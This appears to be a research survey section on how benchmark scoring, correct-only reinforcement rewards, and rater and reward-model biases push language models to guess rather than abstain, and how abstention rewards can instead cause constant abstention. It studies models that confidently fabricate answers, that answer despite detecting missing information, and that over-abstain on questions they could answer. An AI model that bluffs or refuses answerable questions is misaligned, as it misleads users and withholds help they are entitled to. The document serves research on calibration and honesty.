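The revision, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), keeps the theory and adds an experiment. It uses the term "open rubric" for questions that state their scoring, and mostly presents the rule as a reward for abstaining rather than a penalty for errors. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores t and an error scores 0. This creates the same threshold as the penalty and is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

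The experiment tested four models at default settings on the full SimpleQA set. The researchers first asked the questions without mentioning scoring. They then added a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, the same model judges whether the two answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. Finally, they repeated both conditions with the scoring stated. The table gives results per 100 questions, with wrong answers and abstentions calculated from the published accuracy and net score.

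| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Right when told to guess | Right when told to guess, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 71 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 50 | 51 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 | 47 |

When the scoring wasn't stated, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and a third of Claude's. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a lab that looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty Kalai and colleagues tried, including zero.

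The result at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because the check was different. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalized, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. That would probably also help on an ordinary accuracy test if the prompt told the model to guess.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still far too little. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake therefore changes its behaviour but does not make it well calibrated.

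When GPT-5 mini was told that only correct answers counted, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% of the questions and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. Most of the additional answers were wrong.

The best-known criticism is the academic Wei Xing's Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, which accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but predicts that they would ruin ChatGPT. Xing argues that people want confident answers to everything, that working out how sure a model is takes extra computation, and that business incentives therefore favour guessing.

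The consistency check does take more computation, since it needs three responses instead of one. But a model can also learn to abstain in a single response, as GPT-5 mini does, and OpenAI says that knowing one's limits takes much less computation than being accurate. For example, a model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori.

Xing's point about users doesn't refute the proposal, because a benchmark can use a 75% threshold without requiring chatbots to do the same. But it does expose a gap, since Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. A model could follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess freely in ordinary chats. Even with better benchmarks, the developer has to choose how the model behaves when a prompt includes no threshold.

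### The same rule inside training

Training with verifiable rewards can apply right-or-wrong scoring directly to a model, whereas public benchmarks affect the model indirectly, by influencing what its developers keep. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, Vempala argues that post-training encourages confabulation by penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

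GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose that in eight attempts the model gives one right answer and five wrong ones, and abstains twice. If only the right answer earns a point, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so training makes it more likely. The wrong answers and the abstentions are all 0.4 below, so training makes them all less likely by the same amount. If no attempt is right, the rewards are all equal and training changes nothing.

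So training with this reward can make abstaining less likely but never more likely, while a guess becomes more likely whenever it happens to be right. This follows from the arithmetic only for the problems in the training set, which are mostly mathematics and programming. Experiments are needed to show whether the habit spreads to other questions, such as those about harmonica players.

### What happened to open models

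Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the most direct experiment in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. With every question, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

They then tested the models on questions with no answer. On math word problems with no solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other models also abstained less, and most rates after training were close to zero. The models also abstained less on factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?", although training had included only mathematics. Because the same models were given the same tests before and after training, differences in pretraining can't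 explain the change.

Shi and colleagues also tried replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of the unsolvable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model barely improved until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

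All the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so the 99% doesn't show whether the model could still answer a factual question it knew. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything except mathematics would have got the same score.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested more models on a wider range of questions. It has over 35,000 unanswerable questions. A small language model classified whether each response abstained, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Expressions of uncertainty and caveats counted as abstention, so the measure includes some hedging.

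Researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented information that was missing from the question. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt that their final answers omitted.

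This result is weaker evidence against correct-only rewards than it seems, though it is often cited for that purpose. Both reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions from other models, without rewards. They may have picked up the habit of always reaching an answer from those solutions, which came from models trained with rewards, but the comparison can't show that.

A smaller but more relevant part of the study tested Tülu 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention on unanswerable questions generally improved through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, except where the question left out necessary context. It got worse after the last stage, which used verifiable rewards. This pattern matches the prediction of the incentive argument, and it also shows that post-training as a whole needn't reduce abstention.

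Newer models show a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Falcon-H1, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions did better at answering. Reasoning training usually raises accuracy on solvable problems, which could explain part of that shift, so the shift alone may overstate the damage to abstention.

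The reasoning versions detected that something was missing within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, but carried on anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain. Both findings suggest that the models lack the habit of abstaining more than the ability to tell when they should.

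Longer reasoning can have a similar effect without any further training. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the model s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but it abstained less often on one set of unsolvable problems and no more often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 abstained less on robot planning tasks at higher reasoning levels.

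Nearly all of this evidence comes from unanswerable questions rather than questions about obscure facts. The experiments make it likely that rewarding only correct answers also encourages guessing about obscure facts, but they don't measure how much.

### The same leaderboards, different models

Labs compete on mostly the same public leaderboards, so the leaderboards alone can't explain why their models differ. In the SimpleQA experiment, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on about 33%, with the same prompts and grader. The incentive to guess may explain why three of the four models abstained so rarely, but it doesn't explain why Claude abstained much more often.

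Claude got 37% of the questions right by default and 46% when told to guess. Its caution therefore lowered its accuracy, the measure most leaderboards use, by about nine points, but Anthropic released it anyway. Google's recent models have also become much more cautious, while accuracy remained the standard measure on most benchmarks. A lab can evidently choose to train its models to be cautious even when benchmarks reward guessing.

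Models from the same lab can differ as much as models from different labs. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time. The Claude models ranged from 36.1% to 48.5%, and the Gemini models were near 6%. OpenAI's models therefore had both the lowest and the highest rates, even though the company faces the same leaderboards with all of them.

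The researchers also replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, which should have made the models abstain far more often. On average, the models abstained only 5 percentage points more often. A model's general tendency to abstain mattered much more than whether the correct answer was among the options.

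## Do human raters and reward models mark down "I don't know"?

Labs face the same public leaderboards, but each hires its own raters, writes its own instructions for them and trains its own reward models on their choices, so preference training could make one lab's models guess more than another's. Studies since 2023 have mostly found that preference training favours confident wording. They provide less evidence about outright abstention, because most tested hedged answers instead.

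### From comparisons to a score

A reward model gives each response a single number, its score. The usual link between these scores and raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised to rank competitors from paired contests. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that raters prefer the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first answer leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) write this as minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

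An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) then uses the scores to train the assistant. DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, so the assistant can learn the same preferences.

Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A false statement lowers a response's score only if raters tend to reject responses like it.

### When a made-up answer beats an honest one

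Suppose a user asks who played harmonica on the *Rockford Files* theme. One response wrongly names Toots Thielemans, and the other is "I don't know". A rater who doesn't know the answer and doesn't look it up sees only the first response as helpful.

Suppose raters give an abstention 0, an error they miss +0.5 and an error they notice −1. If they miss 80% of errors, a confident wrong answer averages 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.2, so training favours it over abstaining. If they notice a share d of errors, the average is 0.5 − 1.5d, which is lower than the 0 for abstaining once d passes one third.

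A guess also has some chance q of being right. If a right answer scores +0.5, the same as an error nobody notices, answering beats abstaining when q is above 1 − 1/(3d).

| Errors that raters catch | Average score of a wrong answer | Confidence threshold for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.20 | 0% |
| 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | −0.25 | 33% |
| 80% | −0.70 | 58% |
| 100% | −1.00 | 67% |

Perfect raters would teach the model to answer only when it is more than 67% sure. Raters who catch fewer than a third of errors would teach it to answer every question, as grading on accuracy alone does.

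Abstaining does worse under simple comparisons, which record which response won but not by how much, so a noticed error counts no more than a missed one. If raters choose the abstention whenever they notice the error and the false answer whenever they don't, abstaining comes out ahead only if they catch more than half of the errors. If they catch 20%, the false answer wins 80% of the comparisons and scores about 1.4 points higher than the abstention under the Bradley–Terry formula.

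### What raters choose

Raters find a refusal much easier to spot than a factual error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers mark the faults in 900 texts while a separate group rated the same texts for overall quality. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Refusals lowered the quality rating more than any other fault did, and far more than factual errors did.

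The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A model that won't summarise an article it has been given has failed the task, so the penalty may be a different size when a model can't answer a question.

Their second experiment is more informative about tone. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, then checked a subset of the results themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts, so a confident tone would lower the detection rate in the example above. They also thought the cautious texts had more errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

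Ordinary users also tend to vote against responses that cite a lack of ability or information. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two models and vote for the better response. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses sorted the refusals by reason. Normal responses won 36% of the time. Refusals that cited a lack of ability or information won 16% of the time, or 13% against a normal response, and policy refusals won 8%.

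This is the most direct evidence that admitting ignorance loses votes, but it doesn't show that people prefer fabrication. The category includes replies such as "I cannot access real-time legal databases", and the other model probably had the right answer in many cases. Pasch also found that refusals did better when they were detailed and engaged with the request, so a bare "I don't know" may be the worst way to abstain.

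The bias against expressing uncertainty is small in the data that developers used to train reward models. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, for expressions of uncertainty. These appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Some of that gap may be justified, since a writer who hedges is more often wrong. Emphatic expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in the rejected texts.

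### What reward models learn

Reward models can have a much stronger bias than those percentages suggest. Zhou and colleagues used an open reward model, trained on the same four datasets, to score short answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 points implies raters would choose the plain statement over the hedged one more than 99% of the time.

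That figure probably overstates this model's bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it on other questions, comparing its scores for each wrong answer with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The model scored the version without this opening higher in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on the test.

The newer reward models in the study were mostly worse. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a standard leaderboard for reward models, scored the plain wrong answer higher than the hedged one in at least 90% of cases on all four tests. Across the five models, a correct answer beat a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer contained the hedge. In one exception, a model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, the test closest to the factual questions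 in this report.

Reward models also favor high confidence when it is stated as a number. Leng and colleagues added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and 0 to 3 to an otherwise identical copy. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when human raters had rejected the response.

None of these reward-model tests included a plain "I don't know". A reward model that marks down hedging might mark down abstention at least as much, because abstaining is less helpful than a hedged answer, but this is an inference.

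### Confidence before and after training

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. They plot the probability the model gave to its answers on multiple-choice exam questions against how often those answers were right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points after. The charts cover all of GPT-4's post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of human preferences. They also show the model's internal probabilities rather than anything it told users.

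Zhou and colleagues looked at wording instead. When asked to indicate their confidence, OpenAI's base GPT-3 model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained with human feedback expressed certainty more often. Meta's Llama 2 models also shifted toward certainty after training, although that comparison didn't separate the effects of fine-tuning and human feedback.

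The results from Leng and colleagues are more mixed than their summary, which says that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. For Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, though much of this fall came from higher accuracy rather than better-judged confidence. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 44 to 26 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was the sum of its accuracy and calibration error, which rose from about 98% to nearly 100%. For the other model, Mistral-7B, most of the changes were tiny increases in error.

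### How users respond to doubt

People who mark down hedging when they compare responses can still benefit from it. Zhou and colleagues built a game in which participants answered obscure questions about capital cities with help from an AI agent. Participants gained a point for relying on the agent when it was right, lost a point for relying on it when it was wrong, and scored zero for looking the answer up. The net score uses the same values.

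In a first test, 25 people saw only the beginning of each reply, such as "I think it's...". They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when it sounded certain and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. They also relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, so they treated the lack of a hedge as a sign of confidence. This makes a made-up answer especially harmful when it comes without a hedge.

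Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. When Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though Marvin's wording was reliable by then. When the first 20 rounds instead included five right answers with needless hedges, players averaged 66% in those rounds but recovered to 98%. The groups were small and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference in recovery is large.

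Later papers report that users may even like models to express some doubt. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and task accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study that found trust was higher when the stated uncertainty was at a medium level.

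Feedback may explain why these results differ so much from the raters' choices. Marvin's players found out which answers were wrong, so they could learn how useful a hedge was. Raters usually don't find out whether the responses they judged were wrong.

### Changing what raters and graders reward

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", the preference for a fluent wrong answer, among the common errors in preference data. It recommends fact-checking, expert labels and grounding in retrieved documents, all of which help catch more of these errors.

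Some evidence suggests that human raters penalise doubt mainly when they have little else to judge an answer by. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine human judges marked answers as correct or incorrect using a reference answer. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. However, the study used only 100 questions, and the judges assessed correctness rather than preference. Giving raters search tools and enough time to use them would probably help more than telling them to value honesty.

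Scoring truthfulness separately from helpfulness could stop a helpful tone from making up for a false claim, but only if raters check the facts. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses that belonged to a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant but no less accurate, yet the crowdworkers marked them as containing more factual errors. Their poor overall impression of the responses had affected how they scored factual accuracy.

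AI graders are cheaper than people, but they can still be biased against hedged answers even when they have a reference answer. In the same 2024 study of judges, GPT-4o, which also had the reference answers, accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. GPT-4-turbo showed almost no bias. Changing the graders' instructions reduced the bias somewhat but didn't eliminate it, so a lab that writes a rubric for an AI grader should test whether the grader follows it.

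A model may not learn to abstain if its grader lacks the correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two open models on closed-book questions with a reward of 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". A small AI judge without the reference answers accepted 70–80% of the models' initial answers, many of them wrong. Answering therefore earned more reward on average than abstaining, and the models learned to answer everything. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when its training answers were graded against an answer key, with the same reward for abstaining.

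Making an ignorant judge stricter caused a different problem, over-abstention. Yue and Vance raised the judge's standard until it accepted only 35% of the initial answers. It then rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama then abstained on 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known, including the capital of the Roman Empire, while still answering questions about present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had been refusing to give. The model's overall accuracy and abstention rate didn't reveal the problem.

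This loss disappeared when the same small judge could see the reference answers, and also when Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, judged from memory. Real users' questions usually have no reference answer, so the closest practical substitute is a grader with web search. It should help with facts that are easy to find, but on obscure ones it may be as uncertain as the model it is grading.

A lab can also correct the reward model directly. Leng and colleagues trained theirs to give higher scores to high stated confidence when raters had chosen the response, and to low stated confidence when they had rejected it. They also tried a version that leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. On a test of everyday common sense, this second method cut Llama3-8B's calibration error from 17 points under ordinary PPO to 5, with no loss of accuracy. Neither method requires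 fact-checking, which keeps costs down, but if raters chose a fluent false answer, the first method would teach the reward model to favour confidence in it.

Fein and colleagues removed the bias without retraining the reward model. They found the direction in its internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracted it. For Skywork-Llama-8B, this cut the penalty for hedging a correct answer from 27 points to about 1, and the model's score on a general test of reward models barely changed. On PlausibleQA, the corrected model scored the plain version of its preferred answer above the hedged version 74% of the time when that answer was right and 23% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 99% and 87% before the correction. The reward model apparently had useful information about when doubt was appropriate, but the bias towards plain answers had mostly hidden it.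 The researchers didn't train an assistant with the corrected scores, so it isn't known how much more doubt such an assistant would express.

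## What happens when training rewards abstaining?

Instead of correcting a reward model, a lab can give abstentions their own reward, as long as it has training questions with known answers. Such a ternary reward pays +1 for a correct answer, *a* for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with probability q of being right earns q − λ(1 − q) on average if it answers and *a* if it abstains, so answering pays when

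q > (a + λ) / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. It is the abstention reward's position on a scale from the wrong-answer reward (0%) to the right-answer reward (100%), so an abstention reward halfway between the two gives a threshold of 50%. Setting *a* to 0 gives λ/(1 + λ). If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is *a*. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses this last version to decide when a model should stop partway through its reasoning and abstain.

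The table applies the formula to an imaginary, perfectly calibrated model that faces 100 questions. The questions fall into five groups of 20, in which the model is 10%, 30%, 60%, 80% and 95% sure of its answers.

| Penalty λ | Abstention reward a | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 55 | 45 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 25% | 53 | 27 | 20 | 57% |
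| 1 | 0 | 50% | 47 | 13 | 40 | 25% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 47 | 13 | 40 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 35 | 5 | 60 | 8% |
| 5 | 0 | 83% | 19 | 1 | 80 | 1% |
| 20 | 0 | 95.2% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Two labs could train this model with the same penalty of 1 but different abstention rewards, −0.5 and +0.5, and release assistants with hallucination rates of 57% and 8%, respectively. Both assistants would know the same facts, but the more cautious one would give 22 fewer wrong answers and 18 fewer right answers per 100 questions.

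### Changing one number in real models

Most later work builds on an experiment in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) that used rewards of +1, 0 and −1. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained two small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents.

Without documents, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 53 to 21 per 100 on average, while its right answers barely changed, from 32 to 31. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61 to 13, but its right answers also fell, from 23 to 19. When the researchers gave abstentions the same reward as wrong answers, both models almost completely stopped abstaining, and their wrong answers rose to 63 and 71 per 100.

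In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping right answers at +1 and wrong ones at −1. They trained two models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Wei and colleagues ran a similar test with Llama, using questions from CRAG and giving the model documents with them. The table gives results per 100 questions.

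| Model | Abstention reward | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B, medical exams | −0.5 | 25% | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| | −0.25 | 38% | 46 | 46 | 7 |
| | 0 | 50% | 15 | 6 | 78 |
| | +0.3 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical exams | −0.5 | 25% | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| | −0.25 | 38% | 60 | 33 | 7 |
| | 0 | 50% | 56 | 27 | 16 |
| | +0.3 | 65% | 48 | 10 | 41 |
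| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | −0.5 | 25% | 58 | 27 | 15 |
| | 0 | 50% | 57 | 19 | 24 |
| | +0.5 | 75% | 51 | 16 | 34 |

Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining, and most of the change came when the reward for abstaining rose from −0.25 to 0. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right when it had to answer. If it was roughly 47% sure of most of its answers, raising the confidence threshold for answering from 38% to 50% would make it abstain on most questions at once. Qwen changed more gradually, which suggests that it was better at distinguishing the questions it knew from the ones it didn't.

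Abstaining more didn't necessarily raise the net score. With the highest reward for abstaining, Qwen gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the untrained model given the same option to abstain, but also 17 fewer right ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so any of the medical figures could be off by up to ten points, though the overall trend is much larger.

Llama's results are steadier and closest to those of the imaginary labs. By Artificial Analysis's formula, its hallucination rate was 64% with an abstention reward of −0.5, 45% with 0 and 32% with +0.5. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best setting, but they measure truthfulness by the net score, which, like that setting, gives abstentions zero points. If each abstention earned half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score 52 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.

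Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, kept the abstention reward at 0 and raised the penalty for errors instead, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised its abstentions from almost none to 34%.

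The model's behaviour before this training also matters, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite initially abstained only 0.03% of the time, and after training with an abstention reward of −0.25 it never abstained. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples that included "I don't know" and then trained it with a lower abstention reward of −0.5, it abstained on about 40% of the problems. Two labs could therefore use the same reward and get different abstention rates because their earlier fine-tuning examples differed.

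### Teaching abstention by example

Fine-tuning on examples came before these rewards. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer its training questions, then fine-tuned it to add "I am sure" after answers to questions it had got right and "I am unsure" after answers to those it had missed. The model still gives an answer, so it learns to hedge. They also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty, and later researchers mostly tested a version that replaces it with "I don't know".

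The original method made confidence more informative, though not consistently. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, LLaMA-13B trained this way scored 69 out of 100 for how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, compared with 52 after ordinary fine-tuning. For the smaller LLaMA-7B the gain was only about one point, and on unfamiliar topics in another test R-Tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

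Training a model to imitate "I don't know" responses can make it abstain far too often. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a model trained this way on factual questions abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems and got 2% right, down from 83% before the training. This is probably because imitation shows the model when to abstain but never penalises it for abstaining on a question it could answer. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own current responses, so it can discourage abstaining on a question that the model answers correctly in another attempt.

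### Rewarding an accurate confidence score

A model can also learn to state its confidence and leave the decision about abstaining to someone else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give each answer with a confidence c between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

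If an answer's chance of being right is q and the model states that chance as c, the average reward is 2qc − c². This is highest when c = q, where the average reward is q². The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions paired with paragraphs of text, some of which lacked the necessary facts. The model's accuracy was 62%, compared with 63% for a model rewarded only for correctness, and its calibration error was 3 points instead of 37. On six other tests, including SimpleQA, its calibration error was 21 points, compared with 46 for the correctness-only model and 40 before training. Much of the improvement carried over to these tests, but a model whose confidence is off by 21 points would still apply a 75% threshold badly.

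An RLCR model always answers, so a developer who wants abstentions has to hide answers below a chosen confidence. The developer could use a high cutoff for medical advice and a low one for a quiz without retraining the model. But this flexibility may lower the model's score. Mohamadi and colleagues compared an RLCR-style model with their own models, each trained for a single penalty, and their own models scored higher whenever wrong answers carried a penalty.

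Training one model to follow a penalty stated in the prompt would offer similar flexibility, but it has worked poorly so far. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model was trained on questions that each came with a randomly chosen threshold, but its abstention rate afterwards barely changed with the threshold. In a similar experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, abstention rose by 8 percentage points across the range of stated penalties, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. They suggest that the changing penalty acts partly as noise during training, so the model learns a response to the average. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes another method for the same goal, on the grounds that a fixed penalty imposes one attitude to risk on every user.

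### Why the reward may not produce its threshold

With a penalty of 20 for wrong answers, a model should answer whenever it is more than 95% sure. The model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with this penalty abstained on every puzzle, so it scored zero. But the model they had trained with a penalty of 10 averaged +0.56 per puzzle when they scored its answers with the penalty of 20. The same starting model could therefore have learned a much better policy when trained with the penalty of 20, but it didn't.

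Part of the problem is how algorithms such as GRPO turn rewards into changes to the model. GRPO scores each response by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below its group's average. This score, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages the response.

Consider a group of eight responses with seven wrong answers and one abstention, where the abstention earns *d* more than a wrong answer. The average reward is d/8 above the reward for a wrong answer. The abstention is therefore 7d/8 above the average, and each wrong answer is d/8 below it. The standard deviation is

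√[((7d/8)² + 7 × (d/8)²) / 8] = √7 × d/8

Dividing 7d/8 by this gives the abstention an advantage of √7, or about +2.65, while each wrong answer gets about −0.38. The gap *d* cancels out, so a reward difference of 0.01 between abstaining and being wrong has the same effect as a difference of 100.

Normalising rewards within a group of responses can push a model to abstain even when its reward favours answering. Suppose right answers earn 1, abstentions 0.01 and wrong answers 0. A model should then answer whenever its chance of being right is above 1%, so one with a 5% chance should answer. But if one of its eight responses is an abstention, there is a 70% chance that the other seven are all wrong. The abstention then gets a normalised score of +2.65, the same as a single right answer would get among seven wrong ones.

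The distortion reverses once a model abstains most of the time. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty. The two cancel out on average when the answer has a 50% chance of being right, so training behaves as if the penalty were 1. A developer who sets a penalty of 10 wants the model to answer only when it is at least 91% confident, but at this stage training would encourage answers that are 60% likely to be right.

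### How models collapse into constant abstention

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with TruthRL's rewards on Natural Questions, a large set of factual questions, and found that the push towards abstaining became dominant. Among the groups of responses from which the models could learn anything about abstaining, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions.

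With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. Larger batches kept the model from abstaining on everything, but accuracy still fell early in training. In the main results, Qwen abstained on 83% of the questions and answered 12% correctly, down from 23% correct before training.

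Groups that contain a right answer don't necessarily correct this. Wei and colleagues say these groups discourage abstention, but with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, they do so only when right answers outnumber wrong ones. In a group with one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention still gets an advantage of about +0.9. This is consistent with a 50% threshold, where a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, but it means that few groups discourage abstention while a model is still weak.

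Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and their model still collapsed at a penalty of 20, so that step isn't the only cause. Che and colleagues offer a more general explanation. If answering every question would lose points overall, training makes the model less likely to answer questions in general, including easy ones.

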